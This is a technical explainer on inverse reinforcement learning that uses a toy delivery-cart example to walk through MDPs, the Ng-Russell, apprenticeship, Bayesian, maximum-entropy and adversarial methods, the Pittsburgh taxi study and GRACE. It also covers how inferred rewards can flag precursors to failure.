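# Inferring an agent's objectives from its behaviour and detecting precursors to failure without labels

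## Agents, rewards and behaviour logs

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it did. The agent can be a taxi driver, an animal, a robot or a piece of software. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes down a score, called the reward, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that scores highly. IRL starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward that explains it. This is an *implicit reward*, since an observer attributes it to the agent and nobody wrote it down.

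Operators of aircraft, machines or robots often face a second problem with the same data, which is to tell whether a run is heading for an *adverse event*, such as an aborted landing or a broken bearing. They want to detect a *precursor*, roughly an earlier event that makes the adverse event more likely. Usually nobody has labelled the precursors, and at best the logs record which runs ended badly.

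Both problems start from a *behaviour log*, an ordered record of the states an agent was in and the actions it took. In a small example, an automatic cart carries goods from a store to a depot. It picks one of two routes at the store and cannot turn back.

| Route | Places the cart passes through | Steps | Trips in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | puddle, depot | 2 | 2 |
| Long | lane 1, lane 2, lane 3, depot | 4 | 8 |

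So the log covers ten trips, eight long and two short. Nothing in it records why the cart went the way it did.

### The Markov decision process

Nearly all work on IRL describes the agent's situation as a *Markov decision process* (MDP). Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build it from six ingredients, $(S, A, \tau, \mu_0, R, \gamma)$:

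- $S$ is the set of states. The cart has six: the store, the puddle, three stretches of lane and the depot.
- $A$ is the set of actions. At the store these are "short" and "long"; after that the cart can only carry on.
- $\tau(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. For the cart every such probability is 0 or 1. For an aircraft in gusty wind it would not be.
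- $\mu_0$ is the distribution of starting states (here, always the store).
- $R(s, a, s')$ is the reward function, which gives a number to each transition.
- $\gamma$, the discount factor, sets how much the future counts: a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now has weight $\gamma^t$.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. If anything earlier affects what happens next, the state has to include it.

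A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the rule by which the agent chooses: the probability of each action in each state. One run through the process, $\xi = s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots$, is a *trajectory*, and its *return* is the discounted total of its rewards,

$$G(\xi) = \sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

The *value* $V^\pi(s)$ is the return an agent can expect if it starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. The closely related $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if it first takes action $a$ and follows $\pi$ from then on. An optimal policy gets the highest value available in every state, and that highest value satisfies the Bellman equation,

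$$V^*(s) = \max_a \; \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[ R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s') \right].$$

The most reward an agent can collect from its current state is the reward for its next action plus the most it can collect from the state that follows, when it chooses the action that maximises this sum.

Suppose that the cart receives a reward of $-1$ for each step and an extra $-3$ for entering the puddle. These numbers are invented and do not appear in the log. Trips always end, so we can set $\gamma = 1$ and add up the rewards. The return is $-1 - 3 - 1 = -5$ for the short route and $-4$ for the long route. Hence $V^*(\text{store}) = -4$, and an optimal cart always takes the long route.

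Which route is better depends on the discount factor $\gamma$. Let $w$ be the extra penalty for the puddle. The long route is better exactly when $w > \gamma^2 + \gamma^3$, because its additional penalty falls in the third and fourth steps. With $\gamma = 1$, the puddle penalty has to exceed 2 before the long route is better. With $\gamma = 0.5$, a penalty of 0.4 is enough, because the cart gives little weight to the two late steps. A description of what an agent wants therefore includes its discount factor as well as its rewards.

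Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that one action is generically better than all the others in each state, so an optimal agent would make the same choice every time it was in that state. The cart's choices in the log varied. Any method that infers rewards needs a *behavioural model*, an assumption about what behaviour a given reward would produce, and that model has to allow for the two short trips.

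### What an objective adds to a policy

You can do several things with the cart's log that stop short of saying what the cart is after.

You can describe the cart's policy by saying that at the store it goes long about 80% of the time. You can use that figure to predict the next trip, or to imitate the cart by building another that goes long equally often. The simplest form of imitation is *behavioural cloning*, which fits a map from states to actions like any other prediction rule, without assuming the actions were good.

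An algorithm can imitate an expert well without identifying the expert's objective, so good imitation is weak evidence that anyone has understood that objective. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave an algorithm whose policy performs nearly as well as the expert's under the expert's own reward, even though the algorithm may never recover that reward. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The cart shows why this helps. Over the ten trips it averaged 3.6 steps and 0.2 puddles per trip. A copy with the same averages would get the same total reward whatever the penalties for steps and puddles, so it can match the cart's performance without those penalties being known.

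The table of frequencies and the invented reward make different predictions when the environment changes. If roadworks stretch the long route from four steps to eight, the table still predicts the long route 80% of the time, because it doesn't take route length into account. The invented reward gives $-8$ for the long route and $-5$ for the short one, so it predicts that the agent will switch to the short route.

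Economists have argued along these lines for decades. They call a summary of behaviour a "reduced-form" model and an account of the preferences behind it a "structural" model. Rawat and Rust give the example of Danish car taxes. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, and the tax has varied so little that past data could not show what a lower one would do. Gillingham and colleagues used car owners' behaviour under the high tax to estimate their preferences, then computed how they would buy and trade cars under other taxes. They found that combining a lower tax on new cars with a higher one on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon emissions. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a similar example from finance, where assessing a tax on transactions requires knowing investors'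 preferences for trading, not just their current trading policy.

None of this works if the attributed objective merely restates the agent's policy, and such an objective is easy to construct. One example is a reward that scores each action by the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it. Rawat and Rust note that this reward reproduces any behaviour perfectly under the usual model of noisy choice. However, it gives no information about how the agent would respond to roadworks. An attributed objective therefore has to be tested on more than its fit to the behaviour log. This problem is one instance of a wider ambiguity in what behaviour reveals.

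On one view, which goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, attributing an objective to an agent is justified to the extent that doing so predicts what the agent does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) turns this into a measure. It starts with a candidate utility function, such as +1 if a mouse gets the cheese and −1 otherwise. It then finds the most random behaviour compatible with each level of expected utility, and measures how well the best-fitting of these behaviours predicts the agent's actual policy. In an MDP, this amounts to adjusting a single parameter, which controls how reliably the agent picks better actions, until the predictions are as accurate as possible.

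*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects that such a number only measures how well a formal model fits a system, so it cannot objectively measure anything in the system. That description of the number seems right, but how much the objection matters depends on the use. A model that merely fits is enough for forecasting the cart's next hundred trips on the same roads, while predicting what the cart will do on roads it has never seen relies on more than fit.

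*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists conditions under which behavioural experiments could identify a goal in principle. These are that the observer sees everything, the agent really does maximise a utility function, its behaviour generalises perfectly to new environments, and the observer can design those environments and test the agent in them. An ordinary log fails the last condition because its reader can't change the environment, so someone reading the log of the cart's ten trips could not have moved the puddle.

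### The inverse problem and its cousin in economics

In *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*, Russell (1998) first posed the problem of recovering a reward from behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000) gave the standard mathematical treatment in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They assume that the observed behaviour is optimal in an MDP. In the notation above, the problem is to find a reward function $R$ for which a given policy $\pi$ is optimal, given $S$, $A$, $\tau$ and $\gamma$.

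They studied two versions of the problem. In the easier one, the observer knows the entire policy, including what the agent would do in states it seldom visits. In the realistic one, the observer has only a finite set of trajectories, such as the ten trips. Ten trips are too few to distinguish a cart that goes the long way 80% of the time from one that does so 70%.

Ng and Russell wanted to infer rewards for two purposes: to model how animals and people learn and choose, and to obtain a reward function for training a machine. They expected the reward to be worth extracting because it is often a "much more parsimonious description of behavior" than the policy. For example, a driver's policy covers every junction in a city, while the reward might be a few weights on time, distance and tolls. How accurate the inferred reward must be depends on its use. Skalse and Abate observe that an engineer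 who wants a competent imitator does not need the inferred preferences to be the real ones, so long as they help. Someone who wants to know the agent's actual objectives does need them to be accurate.

Economists studied a version of this problem well before computer scientists did, under the name *revealed preference*, the idea that what people buy is evidence of what they want. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, make the link explicit by restating IRL as the statistical problem of eliciting a decision maker's preferences. They assume the observer knows the dynamics of the environment but not the preferences, and they keep the two separate. The main difference is that models of customers' tastes usually deal with choices between fixed options, whereas an agent in an MDP chooses actions that change which options it will have next.

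In the economic tradition, researchers also test whether an agent maximises anything before asking what it maximises. IRL researchers mostly skip this step. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, sets out the test, which rests on a 1967 theorem by Afriat.

Suppose a shopper buys two pears at 2 each on a day when apples cost 1. Two apples would have been cheaper, so the shopper must prefer two pears to two apples. The next day the prices swap and the same shopper buys two apples, which implies the opposite preference. These preferences form a cycle, so no utility function on which more is always better can produce both purchases. By Afriat's theorem, some such utility function explains every purchase in the data if and only if the data contain no cycle of this kind, of any length.

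Purchases can fail the test only because it assumes that more is always better. Without that assumption, a constant utility function would explain any set of purchases. An MDP has no equivalent assumption by default. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the cart's, so every agent trivially maximises some reward. IRL, as Ng and Russell formulated it, assumes that the agent is an optimiser and infers the reward without first testing that assumption.

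The assumption that a reward function can express the agent's aim can also fail. Suppose the cart's owner wants it to alternate between the routes. A reward based only on the current state and action cannot capture this, because the store looks the same before every trip. Adding the previous route to the state fixes this, but the observer has to think of adding it. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh list five axioms under which a reward can express a goal, taken from work by Bowling and colleagues. Two of them, familiar from the shopper example, are that preferences must rank any two outcomes and must not be circular.

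### Where the two questions meet

Once there is a reward function, there is a way to say that a particular step was a bad one. The tool is the *advantage*,

$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s),$$

which compares taking action $a$ now, and acting optimally afterwards, with acting optimally throughout. It is never positive. It is zero for an optimal action, and otherwise its size is the price of that one choice. With the invented costs, going long has advantage 0 and going short has advantage $-5 - (-4) = -1$.

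These prices add up. The *regret* of a policy, meaning the value it loses compared with the best available, equals the expected discounted sum of the prices along the way:

$$V^*(s_0) - V^\pi(s_0) = -\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t A^*(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

A cart that goes short on a fifth of its trips averages $-4.2$ per trip when it could average $-4$. The difference of 0.2 is a loss of 1 on each of those trips, averaged over all trips. The shortfall in a long run's total can likewise be split into losses at individual steps, so someone looking for the start of the trouble can go to the steps with the largest losses without labelling any by hand.

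If we infer a reward from an agent's own log by assuming that the agent behaved optimally, every step in that log has zero advantage, including the steps that led to failure. A reward used to detect bad steps therefore has to come from somewhere else, typically from runs by an expert or runs known to have gone well. Even then, the results are only as good as the match between that reward and what the operator cares about. For example, if the experts were indifferent to puddles but water can destroy the new cart's motor, the inferred reward will not flag the step into a puddle that destroys it.

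Some failures also involve no bad choice. If a wheel bearing seizes in lane 2 even though the cart took the right action at every step, the advantages are all zero. The value $V^*(s)$ can still fall before the breakdown if the state includes something like the bearing's temperature and the dynamics model links heat to seizure. If the log holds only positions and actions, the data do not contain the warning, and no choice of reward function can recover it.

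## How a reward function is inferred from behaviour

The ten trips in the cart's log are not enough to determine a reward function, so every IRL method also relies on assumptions. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the classical set-up, in which the observer has a finite set of trajectories and knows all the states, actions and transition probabilities. The observer must then choose a model of how the agent chooses actions. The earliest methods assumed that the agent always chooses the best action. Later methods allow mistakes and treat mistakes that lose more reward as less likely.

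### Rewards that make a policy optimal

Ng and Russell began *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* by describing every reward function under which a given policy is optimal. Write the reward as a vector $R$ with one entry per state. Let $P_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities when the agent takes action $a$ in every state, and relabel the actions so that the policy always picks $a_1$. The value of following the policy satisfies $V = R + \gamma P_{a_1} V$, which rearranges to $V = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$. The policy is optimal exactly when no other action leads, on average, to states of higher value. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives this from the Bellman equation as $P_{a_1} V \ge P_a V$ for every $a$. Substituting for $V$ gives

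$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every other action } a.$$

Everything here except $R$ is known, and the condition is linear in $R$.

Suppose the cart had taken the long route on all ten trips. It has a choice only at the store, so there is one inequality: being in lane 1 must be worth at least as much as being in the puddle. Let each step reduce the reward by $c$ and the puddle reduce it by a further $p$. Three steps remain from lane 1 and one from the puddle, so the condition is $-3c \ge -c - p$, or $p \ge 2c$, which means the penalty for the puddle must be at least as large as the penalty for the two extra steps.

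A reward of zero also satisfies the condition, as it does for every policy, so the inequalities need something to choose among their solutions. Ng and Russell added two preferences, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* summarises. The reward should make the observed action beat the next best one by as much as possible, and it should be small, with most states worth nothing. Together these give a linear programme, meaning a linear function to maximise under linear constraints, which standard software solves quickly:

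$$\max_R \; \sum_s \Big[ Q^\pi(s, a_1) - \max_{a \ne a_1} Q^\pi(s,a) \Big] - \lambda \sum_s |R(s)|,$$

subject to the optimality condition and to $|R(s)| \le R_{\max}$. Without that last bound, doubling every reward would double the margin and the programme would have no solution. The number $\lambda$ sets how strongly it prefers small rewards.

For the cart that always goes long, with a separate reward for each place and $\gamma = 1$, the programme gives all three lanes the largest reward allowed and the puddle the largest penalty when $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. When $\lambda$ is above 1, it gives zero everywhere. The first answer describes a cart that likes lanes, which would explain the trips, but a simple dislike of water would explain them too. The programme returns the first answer because of the two added preferences, and nothing in the log supports it over a dislike of water.

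This method fits the real log poorly, because the cart took both routes. A strictly optimal agent would do that only if the routes were equally good, which requires $p = 2c$. Even then, the method doesn't explain why the cart took one route eight times and the other twice.

Ng and Russell also gave a version for sampled trajectories. It represents the reward as a weighted sum of features and looks for weights under which the expert does better than a growing list of other policies. Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, calls this algorithm not very practical but an important first step.

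### Matching feature counts

Abbeel and Ng made that idea efficient by changing what the algorithm has to achieve. Let $\phi(s)$ be the vector of features of a state, and let the reward be $w \cdot \phi(s)$ for some unknown weights $w$. The *feature expectations* of a policy are the discounted totals of each feature that it can expect to collect,

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\right],$$

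and the policy's value is simply $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$. If the weights have length at most 1 and a policy's feature expectations lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of the expert's, then its value lies within $\epsilon$ of the expert's too. This holds for every such $w$, as it did for the cart's averages in the previous section. The algorithm searches for such a policy:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
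2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin $t$.
3. Stop if $t$ is no more than $\epsilon$.
4. Otherwise compute the optimal policy for those weights, add it to the list and return to step 2.

In the cart example, the features are steps and puddles, and the expert averages 3.6 steps and 0.2 puddles per trip. The algorithm starts with the policy that always goes long, which has 4 steps and 0 puddles. The expert has fewer steps and more puddles, so the weights in step 2 penalise steps and reward puddles, in the ratio of $-0.4$ to $+0.2$. The optimal policy for those weights always goes short, with 2 steps and 1 puddle. The expert's averages lie on the line between those of the two policies, so no weights score the expert above both, and the algorithm stops. A cart that chooses at random before each trip, going long 80%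 of the time, matches the expert's averages exactly. Yet the only reward function the algorithm produced rewards the cart for driving through puddles.

Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of iterations and the number of expert runs needed for a given accuracy both grow only slightly faster than the number of features. They tested the method on a simulated motorway, where one of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles. Each learned policy resembled its demonstration. The learned weights mostly made sense, although the theory doesn't guarantee that they will. The weight on collisions was $-0.077$ for careful driving and $+0.234$ for a style that aimed to hit as many cars as possible. For a driver who kept to the middle lane and ignored other cars, the collision weight was close to zero and the middle-lane weight was 0.81. There was no true reward to compare with, and the researchers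 chose each final policy by inspecting it.

### A probability for every reward

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), dropped the search for a single answer. Their method starts with a *prior*, a probability for each reward function before anyone looks at the log, and returns a *posterior*, the same probabilities revised in the light of the log. This requires a behavioural model that says how likely each action is under each reward. They assumed that the agent is *Boltzmann-rational*, so that it picks better actions more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of their value:

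$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a')}}.$$

The parameter $\alpha$ expresses confidence in the agent's ability to choose well. When $\alpha = 0$, the agent chooses at random, and as $\alpha$ grows, its choices approach optimal. It is doubtful that people or machines choose this way, but the model does allow for the two short trips.

By Bayes' theorem, the posterior probability of a reward is proportional to its prior times the product of these choice probabilities over the whole log. If the cart's penalty per step and $\alpha$ are both fixed at 1, and every puddle penalty is equally plausible beforehand, then the puddle penalty has a posterior mean of 3.59 and a 95% chance of lying between 2.07 and 5.54. Ten trips show that the puddle penalty is probably larger than the detour's, but they are too few to determine by how much.

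An observer can use the prior to encode knowledge of the task. When most states probably carry no reward, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a Laplacian prior, which has a sharp peak at zero. For a task with a goal, they suggest a prior that favours the two extremes of reward, because most states should have a low reward and a few a very high one. Ng and Russell's method is a special case, because it gives the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior when the expert is optimal and the whole policy is known. *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2011) extended this result to most of the earlier algorithms, so methods that seem to have no prior usually contain one.

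Ramachandran and Amir preferred the posterior mean of the reward to the most probable reward, because a posterior often has several separate peaks and the highest peak may not be typical of the distribution. They proved that, if the goal is only to act well, the best policy is the one that is optimal for the mean reward.

That mean is hard to compute, so their algorithm, PolicyWalk, estimates it by taking a random walk through a grid of reward functions, visiting each one roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. Each step changes the reward slightly. The algorithm keeps the current optimal policy and updates it only when the change makes another action better, so it doesn't have to solve the MDP from scratch each time. In simulated worlds of 10 to 1,000 states, PolicyWalk recovered rewards closer to the true ones than Ng and Russell's method did.

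Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that researchers had shown Bayesian IRL working only in fairly simple settings, such as small MDPs with discrete states. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reduces the computation needed by sampling values rather than rewards. Computing a reward from values takes much less computation than computing values from a reward, which requires solving the MDP. The method scales better than PolicyWalk and also handles continuous states.

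### Maximum entropy

Many mixtures of behaviour can have the same feature counts, and Abbeel and Ng gave no principle for choosing one. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed the mixture with the highest entropy, that is, the one spread as evenly as possible over paths while still matching the counts. It adds no preference that the counts do not require. When actions have certain outcomes, this principle leads to a simple formula for the probability of a path $\zeta$:

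$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)},$$

where $f_\zeta$ holds the feature counts along the path, $\theta$ holds the reward weights, and $Z(\theta)$ adds up the numerator over all possible paths so that the probabilities sum to 1. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely.

The cart has only two paths. The long one has reward $-4c$ and the short one $-2c - p$, so

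$$\frac{P(\text{long})}{P(\text{short})} = e^{-4c - (-2c - p)} = e^{\,p - 2c}.$$

In the log this ratio is 8 to 2, so $p - 2c = \ln(8/2) = 1.386$. If the penalty for a step is 1, the penalty for the puddle is 3.386, slightly more than the 3 invented in the previous section. The observer chose $c = 1$, and other pairs with the same $p - 2c$ fit the log just as well.

If roadworks lengthen the long route to eight steps, its cost becomes 8, compared with 5.386 for the short route. With these costs, the model predicts that the cart will take the long route on only about 7% of trips.

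#### How the weights are found

A realistic problem has too many paths for this kind of algebra, so Ziebart and colleagues raised the probability of the log step by step, by following its gradient. For each feature, the gradient is the difference between two averages:

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \tilde f - \sum_\zeta P(\zeta \mid \theta)\, f_\zeta.$$

The first term is the average count observed in the log, and the second is the average count that the current weights predict. With $c = 1$ and $p = 3$, the model predicts that the cart enters the puddle on 26.9% of trips, but it did so on only 20% of the logged trips. The gradient for the puddle weight is therefore $-0.069$, and the algorithm raises the penalty until the two figures agree, at $p = 3.386$. When actions have deterministic outcomes, gradient ascent cannot get stuck below the best fit, because every local maximum is also a global one.

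Computing the predicted counts requires summing over all paths, and the number of paths grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues avoided listing every path by making two passes over the states.

The *backward pass* starts at the destination and assigns each state the total weight of all paths from that state to the destination. For the cart, the depot has weight 1, lane 3 has $e^{-1}$, lane 2 has $e^{-2}$, lane 1 has $e^{-3}$ and the puddle has $e^{-4.386}$. At the store, the long option has weight $e^{-4} = 0.0183$ and the short option has weight $e^{-5.386} = 0.0046$. Dividing each weight by their sum gives a probability of 80% for the long option and 20% for the short one.

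The *forward pass* starts with one cart at the store and sends it onward according to those probabilities. On average, each lane receives 0.8 visits and the puddle 0.2. Adding up the moves gives 3.6 steps per trip, which matches the log. The same two passes also work on a city map, where there are too many routes to list.

#### Paths and single choices

The maximum entropy model resembles the Boltzmann-rational model that Ramachandran and Amir used. The two are identical for the cart, which involves only one choice, but they can differ on longer journeys. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch. The maximum entropy model assigns probabilities to whole paths, so it gives each route a third. The Boltzmann-rational model assigns probabilities to each choice separately. The first junction has two equally good options, so the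 route that shares no stretch gets half and the other two get a quarter each. If an agent split its trips evenly among the three routes, an observer using the Boltzmann-rational model would wrongly conclude that it dislikes the separate route.

The path formula can wrongly favour risky actions when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose one action gives a return of 0 for certain and another gives $+2$ or $-2$ with equal chance. The approximate formula that Ziebart and colleagues used for such cases weights the risky action by the average of $e^{2}$ and $e^{-2}$, which is 3.76, and the safe action by $e^{0} = 1$. It therefore predicts that the agent gambles 79% of the time, although the two actions are equally good on average. Gleave and Toyer trace this to the entropy of the whole path, which includes randomness in outcomes as well as in the agent's choices, so maximising it favours actions with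 unpredictable results. Ziebart later corrected this by maximising *causal* entropy, which counts only the randomness in the agent's actions, given what it knew at the time. The corrected method predicts that the agent picks each action half the time.

Gleave and Toyer also derive the reward weights. They maximise causal entropy subject to matching the expert's feature counts. Each constraint has a multiplier, a number that sets how heavily to penalise a mismatch, and these multipliers are the reward weights. Choosing the reward that makes the log most probable gives the same answer, and this method still works when the reward is a neural network instead of a weighted sum.

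### The Pittsburgh taxis

Researchers usually test IRL on an artificial agent whose reward they know but withhold from the algorithm. Arora and Doshi explain that comparing the two reward functions directly can mislead, because rescaling a reward changes its numbers but not the resulting behaviour. They recommend taking the policy that is optimal for the learned reward and measuring how much value that policy loses under the true reward. When the agent is a person, researchers don't have the true reward, so the main remaining test is how well the learned reward predicts the person's behaviour.

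Ziebart and colleagues ran that test on taxi routes. They collected GPS traces from 25 drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. They represented the road map as an MDP with over 300,000 states, one for each road segment, and about 900,000 possible moves between them. Each trip had its own destination, where penalties stopped accruing, but all trips shared one set of weights on 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of left or hard right turns. After discarding short, circular and noisy trips, they trained the model on a fifth of the data and tested it on the remaining 7,403 trips. The model predicted the route of each test trip from its start and destination.

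| Model | Route distance matched | Trips with at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by road speed | 72.38% | 43.12% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% |
| Boltzmann-rational choice at each junction | 77.30% | 50.37% |
| Cheapest route, using the weights from the row above | 77.74% | 50.75% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% |

Maximum margin planning, in the second row, is related to Ng and Russell's approach and looks for costs under which the observed routes are clearly better than the alternatives. It also learns costs from the drivers, but it achieves less than half of maximum entropy's improvement over the fastest route. The differences between maximum entropy and every other model were statistically significant. The model of separate choices at each junction already achieves about three quarters of the improvement, and switching to whole paths adds about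 1.5 percentage points of distance matched. The switch has a larger effect on the probabilities. It raises the average log probability of a driver's actual route from $-7.91$ to $-6.85$, which makes a typical route nearly three times as likely.

The study shows that a few weights can summarise a great deal of driving in one city. It is weaker evidence that these weights reflect the drivers' actual preferences, because the test trips came from the same drivers on the same roads, where wrong weights can still predict well, as with the cart.

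The same model can also infer where a driver is heading. For each possible destination, it divides the total weight of all paths there from the driver's current position by the total from the starting point, then multiplies the result by how common that destination is. When a taxi drives west, the remaining paths to eastern destinations have less total weight, so those destinations become less probable. Ziebart and colleagues tried this with five destinations around the city. This problem is much easier than inferring the reward weights from scratch, because the weights are already known and only the destination is unknown.

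### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

The backward pass requires transition probabilities, which often nobody can write down for a system with continuous states, such as the joint angles of a walking robot. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the sum over all paths with samples from a policy that trains alongside the reward. Their method, AIRL, needs only the expert's trajectories and a real or simulated environment in which to train the policy. Engineers have since applied AIRL to gearboxes.

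AIRL repeats three steps. It runs the current policy to collect new trajectories. It then trains a *discriminator*, a classifier that estimates the probability that a given transition came from the expert and not from the policy. Finally it improves the policy so that the discriminator finds the two harder to tell apart. The discriminator has a special form:

$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')} + \pi(a \mid s)}.$$

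Since the policy's probabilities $\pi(a \mid s)$ are known, only $f$ has to be learned. The policy trains on the reward $\log D - \log(1 - D)$, which simplifies to $f - \log \pi(a \mid s)$. The second term is a bonus for acting unpredictably, which makes the objective the same as in maximum causal entropy.

Once the policy copies the expert perfectly, the best discriminator outputs one half every time. That happens only if $e^{f}$ equals the expert's action probability, so $f = \log \pi_E(a \mid s)$. This is the empty reward from the previous section, which fits any behaviour and gives no guidance about roadworks.

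Fu and colleagues therefore split $f$ into two parts:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

The first part, $g$, is the reward to keep. The second is a *shaping term*, which rewards the agent for moving to a state with a higher $h$ and penalises it for moving to a lower one. Terms of this form never change which policy is optimal. For the discriminator to work, $f$ must reflect how good the next state is, which depends on the particular environment. The shaping term holds this information so that it does not end up in $g$, and an engineer can discard the term after training.

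In the cart example, $f = \ln 0.8 = -0.223$ for the long route. This is meant to divide into a reward of $-1$ for the step and a non-reward part, $-3 - (-3.777) = 0.777$. The $-3$ is for what remains from lane 1 and the $-3.777$ is for the store, and both are logarithms of weights from the backward pass.

Fu and colleagues proved that $g$ recovers the true reward up to a constant if outcomes are certain, the true reward depends only on the state, and chains of links connect every state to every other. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from some third state. The cart's road map fails the last condition because only lane 1 and the puddle are linked, so AIRL could divide $f$ differently there.

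The experiments tested whether a learned reward still works after the environment changes. In one, an agent learned a maze where it had to go round a wall on the left, and then faced a maze with the opening on the right. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. The other methods had learned to value the old path, which was now blocked. In another, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run, and then the researchers shrank and disabled two of its legs. A new policy trained on the AIRL reward turned the body round, crawled on the hind legs and scored 130. A policy trained on the true reward scored 316, and every competing method scored below zero. The AIRL reward clearly captured something about moving forward, though much less than the true reward.

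Restricting the reward to states makes it transfer better to new environments but makes the method worse at copying behaviour in a familiar one. On Half-Cheetah, a standard running task, the state-only version scored 892 and the unrestricted version 1,840 when the environment stayed the same.

Adversarial training alone does not guarantee that the learned reward matches the true one. *Hybrid-AIRL* (2025) therefore adds a penalty for the squared difference between the two on the expert's trajectories. This helps an engineer who knows the true reward for those trajectories, but an observer trying to infer an unfamiliar agent's objectives does not know it, and without it the method reduces to ordinary AIRL.

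### Error bars and readable rewards

Most of these methods return a reward function without estimating how much error the limited data may have introduced. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) provides confidence intervals for quantities that depend on the reward, under the same soft choice model as maximum causal entropy. It also shows that the empty reward $\log \pi(a \mid s)$, although it is not the true reward, gives the correct difference in value between policies in an unchanged environment, and so ranks them correctly.

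The cart example confirms this. Under the log-probability reward, always going long is worth $\ln 0.8$ per trip and always going short is worth $\ln 0.2$. The difference is 1.386, the same as the figure for $p - 2c$ found above, and calculating it requires no assumption about the cost of a step. Its standard error is 0.79 with ten trips and would be 0.25 with a hundred trips in the same proportions. To recover the reward itself, the observer has to assume something more, such as a reward of zero for one reference action in every state.

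A reward function represented by a neural network is also hard to read, so *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) infers one written as a short Python program. A language model first writes a set of candidate reward functions based on expert and random trajectories. An evolutionary search then improves them. Each candidate gets a fitness score, based on AIRL's discriminator, for giving high values to expert states and low values to the others. The language model revises promising candidates using their code and examples they scored wrongly, and the best programs are kept for the next round. If necessary, an agent then trains on the best reward function, and its trajectories are added to the negative examples, which exposes loopholes absent from the original data.

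The team first tested GRACE on BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds with instructions such as picking up an object or opening a door. Eight expert trajectories per task were enough for the program to separate expert from non-expert states perfectly on held-out data. Agents trained on a single reward for many tasks succeeded 92% of the time, against 95% with the true reward. GAIL, an adversarial imitation method related to AIRL, reached 31% with 2,000 trajectories per task. The comparison somewhat favours GRACE, because its programs read a symbolic grid that lists each object, while the GAIL baseline worked from images. The researchers also treated only the last state of each expert run as a positive example, since these tasks end on success. This reduces the problem to recognising a finished task and leaves out the kind of trade-offs along the way that were central to the taxi study.

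BabyAI's published tasks may also have been in the language model's training data, so the team added three levels of its own. On one, which involves opening a matching door, agents trained on GRACE's reward succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 79% for agents trained on the true reward. On another, both succeeded only 9% of the time. The method therefore works on unfamiliar goals, but its near-perfect results on well-known ones probably depend partly on the language model's training data.

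GRACE also learned rewards for timer and stopwatch tasks in an Android clock app, using 8 to 12 demonstrations of each. The negative examples came from other apps, such as the calculator and the calendar. A program that only checked whether the clock app was open could separate the two groups, so high accuracy on this data is weak evidence that the reward identifies a running timer. Someone can look for this mistake in GRACE's reward by reading the code to see whether it checks the timer, whereas a neural network would have to be probed from outside.

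This readability depends on states that a program can describe. In simulated robot control, GRACE's average return on the ant was 6,085, close to the 6,239 achieved with the true reward and higher than the returns of AIRL and GAIL. On the humanoid, whose state is a much longer list of numbers, GRACE scored 5,921, while AIRL and GAIL both exceeded 6,500. The researchers suspect that the language model has trouble reasoning about such long arrays, and they expect neural networks to remain better for raw inputs such as camera images.

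## Why the same behaviour fits many reward functions

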